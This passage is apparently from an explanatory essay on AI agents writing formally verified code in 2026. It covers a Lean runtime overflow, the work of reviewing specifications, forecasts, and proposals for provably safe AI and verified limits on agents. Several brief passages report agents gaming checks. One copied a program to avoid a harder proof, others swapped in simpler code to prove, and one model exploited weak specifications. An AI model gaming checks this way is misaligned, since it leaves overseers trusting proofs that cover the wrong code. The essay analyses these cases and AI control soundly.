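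A slightly different number causes a more serious problem in the Lean runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, with the extra 24 for its own records. On a 64-bit machine, this sum starts again from zero at 2⁶⁴. If the file claims to contain 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, then

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps around to 23

The runtime reserves only 23 bytes but reads the file as if it had reserved enough for all the data, overwriting adjacent memory. Attackers often use buffer overflows like this to take control of a program. When the author wrote the post, every version of Lean 4 had the bug and a fix was pending. Bentley's binary search had the same kind of mistake, but this one is in the code that runs proved programs.

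Neither bug contradicts the round-trip theorem, and the fuzzers found no data that failed to return to its original form. But the broader assurance that programs written in Lean don't corrupt memory did fail. That assurance depends on Lean's C++ runtime, which nobody had proved correct. Someone who opens a ZIP file from a stranger needs memory safety as well as the round-trip guarantee.

A bug in the proof checker would be worse in one respect, because it could lead people to accept a false theorem, as in the forged disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Independent checkers reduce that risk, but checking the proof again wouldn't have revealed the runtime bug. To rule out runtime bugs, developers would have to verify the runtime or prove properties of the finished machine code.

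### Proved code can still be poor code

A program can be correct and still be slow, confusing or hard to change. Most specifications cover only a program's results, so a proof that the program meets them doesn't rule out these problems. The agents in Vero proved a matching program correct even though it would be useless for 20 workers, and one of Spiwack's agents copied an entire program to avoid a harder proof. Reviewers would probably have rejected both in ordinary software.

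Formal definitions and proofs can be poorly written too. A definition may be accurate but so awkward that every later proof about it takes twice as long. Galois found that correcting a bad early choice can mean rewriting many definitions and proofs. This matters less if agents do the rewriting, but people still have to read the definitions to know what the theorems mean, and they can easily miss a mistake in a long, repetitive specification.

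An agent may also replace complicated code with a simpler version and prove that correct instead. This can be an improvement if the simpler version does the same job and goes into use. If the original stays in use, the proof looks just as convincing but covers the wrong code, and the bugs may well be in the complicated parts that the agent removed.

### Does human review grow with the code?

Someone has to check that specifications describe what people want, and agents can write them much faster than people can read them. If every new program needs a new specification, doubling the amount of code roughly doubles the reviewing. Reviewers can check only a sample, but then they miss some mistakes.

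Serbanuta and colleagues faced this problem when they rewrote VeriContest's 1,007 specifications for their own verifier. Tests could check only 658 of the new versions. For 178 of the others, they reviewed a sample of 40, which left 138 that had neither passed the tests nor been individually reviewed. They found no mistakes in the specifications they reviewed. An AI agent did much of this work, which saves people time but makes the result depend on the agent's judgement.

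Adding reviewers doesn't always settle the matter. When Zhang and colleagues had three people independently grade the same Lean statements, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of them. They agreed less often on the statements the AI judges had rejected.

Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* presents a way to keep the reviewing fixed as the amount of code grows. People write and check a "specification generator" for a whole type of task, and it then produces the specification for each case automatically. The project used this method to translate the 1,276 statements in a programming textbook from Rocq into Lean:

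1. The generator reads a Rocq statement and produces a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy.
2. An AI agent writes the Lean translation.
3. A tool converts the translation back into Rocq, so that both versions are in the same language.
4. The agent proves that the two versions are equivalent.
5. A program checks the proof and makes sure that the agent hasn't changed the theorem or added unsupported assumptions.

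AI models translated 1,237 of the statements, or 97%, without help. People spent about 15 hours on six very difficult ones, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem Labs estimates that the whole job would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand. Nobody had to write or review a separate specification for each statement.

The hardest part is defining "equivalent". If two statements counted as equivalent whenever people could turn any proof of one into a proof of the other, all true statements would be equivalent, and an agent could translate "my C++ compiler is correct" as "True". Theorem Labs avoids this by comparing how the statements are built. If a statement uses an operation that makes one type out of another, the translated operation must give equivalent results for all equivalent inputs, including those that don't appear in the statement. An agent can't satisfy this rule with an unrelated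 statement that happens to be true.

If the generator's definition of equivalence had been too loose, all 1,276 translations could have been wrong in the same way. But reviewers can spend far longer on one definition than on each of a thousand specifications, and correcting that definition corrects every case.

The method suits work that should leave a program's behaviour unchanged, such as translating it, making it faster or reorganising its code. The old program serves as the specification, so the new one will reproduce any bugs in the old one. The method also suits simple safety properties, because "this program never crashes" means the same thing for every library. The October fuzz-test project generated all its theorems from one such rule.

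Someone has to decide what a new feature should do. Theorem Labs argues that many features in a large system are variations on existing ones, so their specifications could follow from earlier ones. Even if that is true of 90% of changes, people would still have to review the other 10%, and the reviewing would grow tenfold if the number of changes did. A single large system can also need a lot of review. The Signal proof depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, and few of those lines would help specify a web browser.

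## Can one system write strong code and prove it safe?

People who ask whether one system can do both jobs may have different systems in mind:

- A single model writes the specification, the code and the proof, and an independent checker examines the proof.
- A pipeline divides the work. People approve the specification, a model that nobody has to trust writes the code, and other agents search for the proof.
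- An AI comes with a proof that its own behaviour is safe, including everything it does besides writing code.

By late 2026, single models could write some small programs and prove them safe, and pipelines had proved important properties of widely used software. None of these projects proved anything about the behaviour of the AI models involved.

### When one model does everything

For Fang and Xiong's RISC-V interpreter, a single model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote the code, decided what to prove and proved it. Nobody reviewed the specifications.

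zkSecurity describes a project in which Claude Code agents write RISC-V assembly code and prove it correct in Lean. The programs run inside a zkVM, a virtual machine that produces cryptographic evidence that it ran a program correctly. If the program has a bug, the evidence will still be valid. Investigators may then have little to look at except numbers that mean nothing to them, so it makes sense to prove the program correct before anyone relies on it.

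Tolmach and Klaus discuss a case from September 2026 in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a toolkit for building AI agents into Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs, including errors that appear only when events occur in a particular order. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but they don't think such an exercise can show that the code is correct when nobody has reviewed the formal model or the specification.

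One example is a queue that several threads use at once. Before anyone can prove it correct, someone has to decide what "correct" means. The queue might have to return items in the order they arrived, or keep working when one thread stalls, or merely avoid memory errors. They also have to decide whether to assume the computer can run out of memory. An AI model can make all these choices itself, and the checker will accept a valid proof whatever the model chooses.

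A single model is more reliable for finding bugs than for certifying code because, as Keles argues, a bug report is easier for people to judge than a proof.

### When people approve the specification

Chaudhuri and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a pipeline like this to verify Signal, but their agents proved properties of code that Signal's developers had already written. The October fuzz-test project also began with existing libraries.

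*PDD Kit* (November 2026), a prototype from the research groups GitHub Next and Microsoft Research, applies the same division of labour to new code. A team using it first agrees on what the software should do and signs off on it. An agent then writes the code with a proof, which Verus checks, and tests cover whatever the agent can't prove. Before the team adds the code to its project, a reviewer reads a "receipt" instead of every line.

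The prototype grew out of an earlier tool for writing plans with a team. A plan was supposed to work like a contract with the coding agent, but nothing made the agent follow it. A proof can enforce the parts of the plan that the team has turned into a specification.

GitHub Next expects people to spend more time planning and much less time reviewing. Its diagram of this change is only illustrative, so it doesn't show whether total work falls. Reviewers can also approve a faulty specification, as VeriContest's experts did for about 6% of its problems.

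### How the forecasts have fared

Several forecasts can be tested against the results of 2026. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who wants to use mathematical proof to protect people from AI, made his in a 2024 reply to the sceptical essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Galois published its forecast in 2025, and Kleppmann made his that December.

| Forecast | Who and when | State in late 2026 |
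|---|---|---|
| AI will prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026 | Experts cited by Omohundro, 2024 | Correct: an AI model wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days |
| People will be able to use theorem provers without being experts | Galois, 2025 | Partly correct: agents write many proofs alone, but specifications still need expert review |
| Proof writing will become fully automatic in the next few years | Kleppmann, December 2025 | Already true of some large projects, once they have a specification |
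| Verification will probably become mainstream in the foreseeable future | Kleppmann, December 2025 | Too vague to score |

Kleppmann's forecast about proof writing has held up well. Eleven months after he made it, DeepMind's agents proved deep properties of Signal without human help in the search. But proof writing isn't yet fully automated for every program. In August 2026, there were ten repositories out of the 43 in Vero that no agent could finish, and Spiwack had to write the main invariant of his small SAT solver himself. Specialists also designed the systems behind the largest proofs, so those results don't show that an ordinary programmer could do the same.

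Kleppmann also imagined that programmers would stop looking at AI-generated code, just as they rarely look at the machine code that a compiler produces. That hasn't happened yet, at least for Spiwack, who still had to read his agents' code to catch poor algorithms. Kleppmann suspected that culture would soon limit verification more than technology would. So far, writing a faithful specification looks like a larger obstacle than culture, and he expected it to become the main challenge once proving was automatic.

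Full automation would have to replace the kind of expert guidance described in the Galois account. A researcher there used Claude Code to formalise a 2009 paper he co-wrote on multithreaded programs. He wrote almost none of the Lean code himself, but he directed the agent step by step. After 2,535 lines he was about halfway through his plan, and he thought he would have finished much faster by hand.

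Rare mistakes caused much of the delay. Sometimes the agent misunderstood a concept, wrote the misunderstanding into the comments, and later relied on those comments, so the mistake spread. Lean couldn't detect this because the faulty definitions were still valid Lean. The researcher had to use his own experience to find and fix the problem.

He divided the work into five jobs: deciding which concepts and theorems the project needs, expressing them in Lean, breaking large theorems into lemmas, proving the lemmas, and working out why something failed. Agents have improved most at the last three, where they can use Lean's error messages to check their progress. DeepMind still had people guide the specification of Signal, which covers much of the first two jobs. In 2026 the work still needed an expert manager, but more to choose the theorems than to prove them.

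The developers of the 2026 projects expect to verify more software. Chaudhuri and colleagues think their results show that AI can make verification practical for real-world systems. Tolmach and Klaus are attempting projects they would have considered out of reach a few years ago. They expect formal models to be useful even without a complete proof, for example as a standard to test programs against. In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language*, Byron Cook of Amazon Web Services (AWS) says the company is building a Lean framework called Strata to verify code that AI agents write and run on their own.

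All these forecasts come from people who chose to write or speak about the subject, so they may not represent what most researchers expect. The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods can't show whether they do, because it came before AI models could write whole programs and prove them correct.

Many of the forecasters also have something to sell. Anthropic and Google sell the models that wrote the proofs. Amazon sells tools that use Lean to help control AI agents, and has given Lean's developers the largest donation they have ever received. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who appears in Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it*, also runs a verification start-up called &Truth. He is right to argue that testers never know whether they have found every bug, but that doesn't show that customers will find proofs worth the price.

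These interests don't all favour optimism about automation. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells expert help, so they have an interest in saying that specifications still need experts. The best protection against such bias is making claims that outsiders can check, as DeepMind has done by publishing its Lean proofs.

### Why a proof about a program doesn't cover the model

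A proof that a program is correct covers every input to that program. The neural network that wrote the program takes different inputs, namely people's requests, and its outputs include programs. Let N be the network and P the program it writes in answer to one request. The checker establishes a statement of this form:

for every input x, P(x) meets the specification

A similar guarantee about the network would be much broader:

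for every request q and every input x, the program N(q) gives a result on x that meets the specification for q

This would require a correct specification for every possible request. Most requests have none, and some, such as requests for advice, don't ask for a program.

Suppose a model writes 100 programs for LeetCode 34, and 99 of them are wrong. The checker can still pick out the correct one, and the proof of that program will be valid. But the proof doesn't cover the other 99, or what the model would do with permission to send email. So people can use a proved program without trusting the model that wrote it, but the proof gives them no reason to trust the model.

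Proving something directly about a large network is much harder. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the testing library Hypothesis and has also worked on verification, points out in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle.

He also warns against treating a network's arithmetic as exact. Computers round most calculations, so in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic

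(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0

The exact answer is 1. A proof about exact numbers may therefore not apply to the network that runs on a real computer. Bentley's binary search had the same problem.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who works on AI safety, suggests extracting the algorithm a network has learned and verifying that instead of the network. In *Provably Safe AI*, he describes an automated method that took a network trained to add numbers and converted its learned algorithm into a Python program. His team then used Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example but thinks the approach could work more widely.

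The proof applies if people run the extracted program instead of the network. If they keep using the network, they also need to prove that it always gives the same answers as the program. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that ordinary programs can replace networks at the tasks where machine learning works best. If they can't, people will need another way to deal with the risks of the remaining networks.

### Proposals for provably safe AI

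Tegmark and Omohundro set out a more ambitious plan in their 2023 paper *Provably Safe Systems*. They want machines that could be dangerous in the wrong hands, such as drones and DNA synthesizers, to come with proofs of safety. Omohundro accepts that nobody can verify every possible system. He wants engineers to design new systems so that people can prove them safe, as Dijkstra wanted programmers to do with software.

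*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a general framework with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

A simple machine can illustrate the framework. Let x be the distance between the machine's position and its target. Every second a neural network chooses a correction u, and the distance changes from x to

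0.5x + u

This equation is the world model. The safety specification is that x always stays between −2 and 2. Suppose ordinary code limits u to between −1 and 1, whatever the network outputs. If x is between −2 and 2, then 0.5x is between −1 and 1, so the new distance is also between −2 and 2. A machine that starts in the safe range will therefore never leave it.

The proof did not require examining the network. The safe range works like the loop invariant in binary search, because each step preserves it. For more complicated machines, an AI could search for a suitable invariant and a small checker could confirm that it holds.

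But the proof depends on the equation. If the true change is 0.6x + u, a machine at x = 2 can move to

0.6 × 2 + 1 = 2.2

which is outside the safe range. The proof is still correct mathematics, but it doesn't describe the real machine.

### Objections about the physical world

Hatfield-Dodds thinks the framework mostly moves the problem from the AI to the world model. Someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough, and he would rather people studied the dangers directly. He estimates that proving DNA safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

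Andrew Dickson, whose 2024 essay prompted Omohundro's reply, makes a similar argument in more detail. Engineers proved that the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars would run as designed, but not that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. At those rates, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

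Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a year contains 26,280 periods of 20 minutes. Simulating every cell in a body for a year would therefore take at least

36 trillion × 26,280 ≈ 9.5 × 10¹⁷

times as much work, even if human cells were as simple as that one. The simulation would also need to know the state of the body at the start. In 2024 Google scientists finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate a whole brain would need 1.4 million petabytes.

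Some dangers don't have a clear definition. A real photograph can mislead people if someone presents it out of context, so a chatbot's developers can't decide whether an answer is misinformation without knowing how people will use it.

Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. A proof about a circuit doesn't rule out a manufacturing fault or a secret change to the wiring. The problem is worse with an online chatbot, because users can't tell which system is answering them. Dickson concludes that such proofs would be useful only alongside continuous physical inspections.

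Dickson expected better AI to help with proofs but not with modelling the world, at least until AI far surpassed human experts. The results of 2026 support the first part of this prediction. They also show that AI can help against one serious threat, attacks on software, where engineers can describe the systems involved precisely. But nobody in these projects had to model a human body, so the results don't refute what he says about biology.

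### What the defenders reply

A commenter on Dickson's essay complains that he makes the proposals sound harder than they are, since nobody has to simulate a human body to build a DNA machine that provably refuses to make certain known pathogens. The proof would be much more manageable because it concerns a program that compares an order with a list. But it would not protect against a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

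In his reply, Omohundro accepts most of Dickson's points but disagrees about what follows from them. He argues that physicists already have a complete theory of everything people normally encounter, and that each branch of engineering has formal models based on it. Another commenter answers that engineers mostly use different approximations for different problems and have to check those approximations by measurement. He says someone who knew only the fundamental theory couldn't predict how water freezes under pressure. This objection matters more for safety proofs than whether the theory is complete, because a verifier needs a model that people can calculate with.

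Omohundro then narrows his main goal to protecting software, cryptography and computer hardware against attacks by AI. People could accept a design from an AI they don't trust if the design came with a proof they could check. The work on Signal shows that agents can now supply such proofs for real software.

Even in software, some kinds of safety are hard to specify. A commenter who strongly supports proof-carrying code gives the example of a program that sends ordinary requests to other computers. A sequence of harmless-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. The programmer can prove that the program resists attack, but proving that it never harms another system would require a description of every system it might affect.

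Another commenter objects that a hostile AI could avoid the protected infrastructure and build its own elsewhere. Omohundro agrees that this could be a huge problem. His long-term solution requires every AI to run on one proven infrastructure, and he expects the greatest danger to come before that exists.

### Proofs about an agent's limits

Companies already use a more modest form of the idea by proving properties of the software that restrains an AI. Computer Weekly reports that Amazon uses Lean to verify the language customers use to write rules for their AI agents. De Moura's example is a rule that an agent can't access data outside its authorised scope. If the software that enforces the rule is correct, the rule holds even when the network behaves badly.

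Cook says the worst failures come from rules with a subtle gap that allows an agent to do something nobody intended. Proving that the rule language works correctly doesn't close such a gap, because the software will enforce a bad rule as written. A customer has to state separately what the rules must never allow, then prove that they don't allow it. An agent can also do harm within its limits. If it has permission to send email, a proof that it can't read private files won't stop it from sending a false message.

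Hatfield-Dodds supports building verified software with AI, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. Some people hope to avoid dangerous agents by building only tools, which answer questions and take no action. He thinks this would be unstable, because a user could turn a tool into an agent with a simple loop that asks it for the best next action, carries that action out and repeats. Verified code would make the computers around that agent safer, but it wouldn't determine what the agent tried to do.

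### Safeguarded AI changes direction

The British government's research agency ARIA has tested part of this approach through *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme that began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in the physical world under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would persuade people to release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks proofs of safety before the AI can act.

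Dalrymple has since cancelled the programme's plan to pay for specialised AI models. In ARIA's November 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, he explains that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved the £18 million to its software tools. His prediction has held up well for proofs about software, since general-purpose models wrote most of the large proofs of 2026.

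He also expected proof to give AI developers a training signal harder to cheat than tests, because a model has to prove its code correct in every case. That advantage depends on the specification being right; Tan's first model learned to exploit weak specifications.

ARIA later dropped the next round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It had assumed that developers might not make the riskiest kinds of AI openly available, and now considers that assumption false. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann replaced him as director. Some earlier projects continue, including one on medicine supply chains.

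In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, Ammann says timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents build verified software and hardware. It still hopes to extend the method to power grids and medical devices, and is funding work on how AI can search for invariants like the one in the machine example. But its immediate focus is much closer to the pipelines that verify code than to proving a general-purpose AI safe.

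A funding call that closed in July 2026 asked some teams to build and verify critical software and others to attack it. An earlier American military programme, HACMS, is a good precedent. Experts attacked a helicopter that could carry a crew and other systems that included the verified seL4 kernel, and the verified parts held up. Such attacks can expose mistakes in a specification that a proof checker would not detect.

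Ammann accepts two of the critics' main points. She says people need good reason to believe that a proof describes the actual system, which was one of Dickson's objections. She also says the benefits of using AI for verification depend on how reliable and well aligned the AI is, even if nobody has to trust it blindly. The programme is therefore watching whether methods for aligning AI keep working as models improve, and whether it can expect the most advanced models to remain reasonably steerable through 2030.
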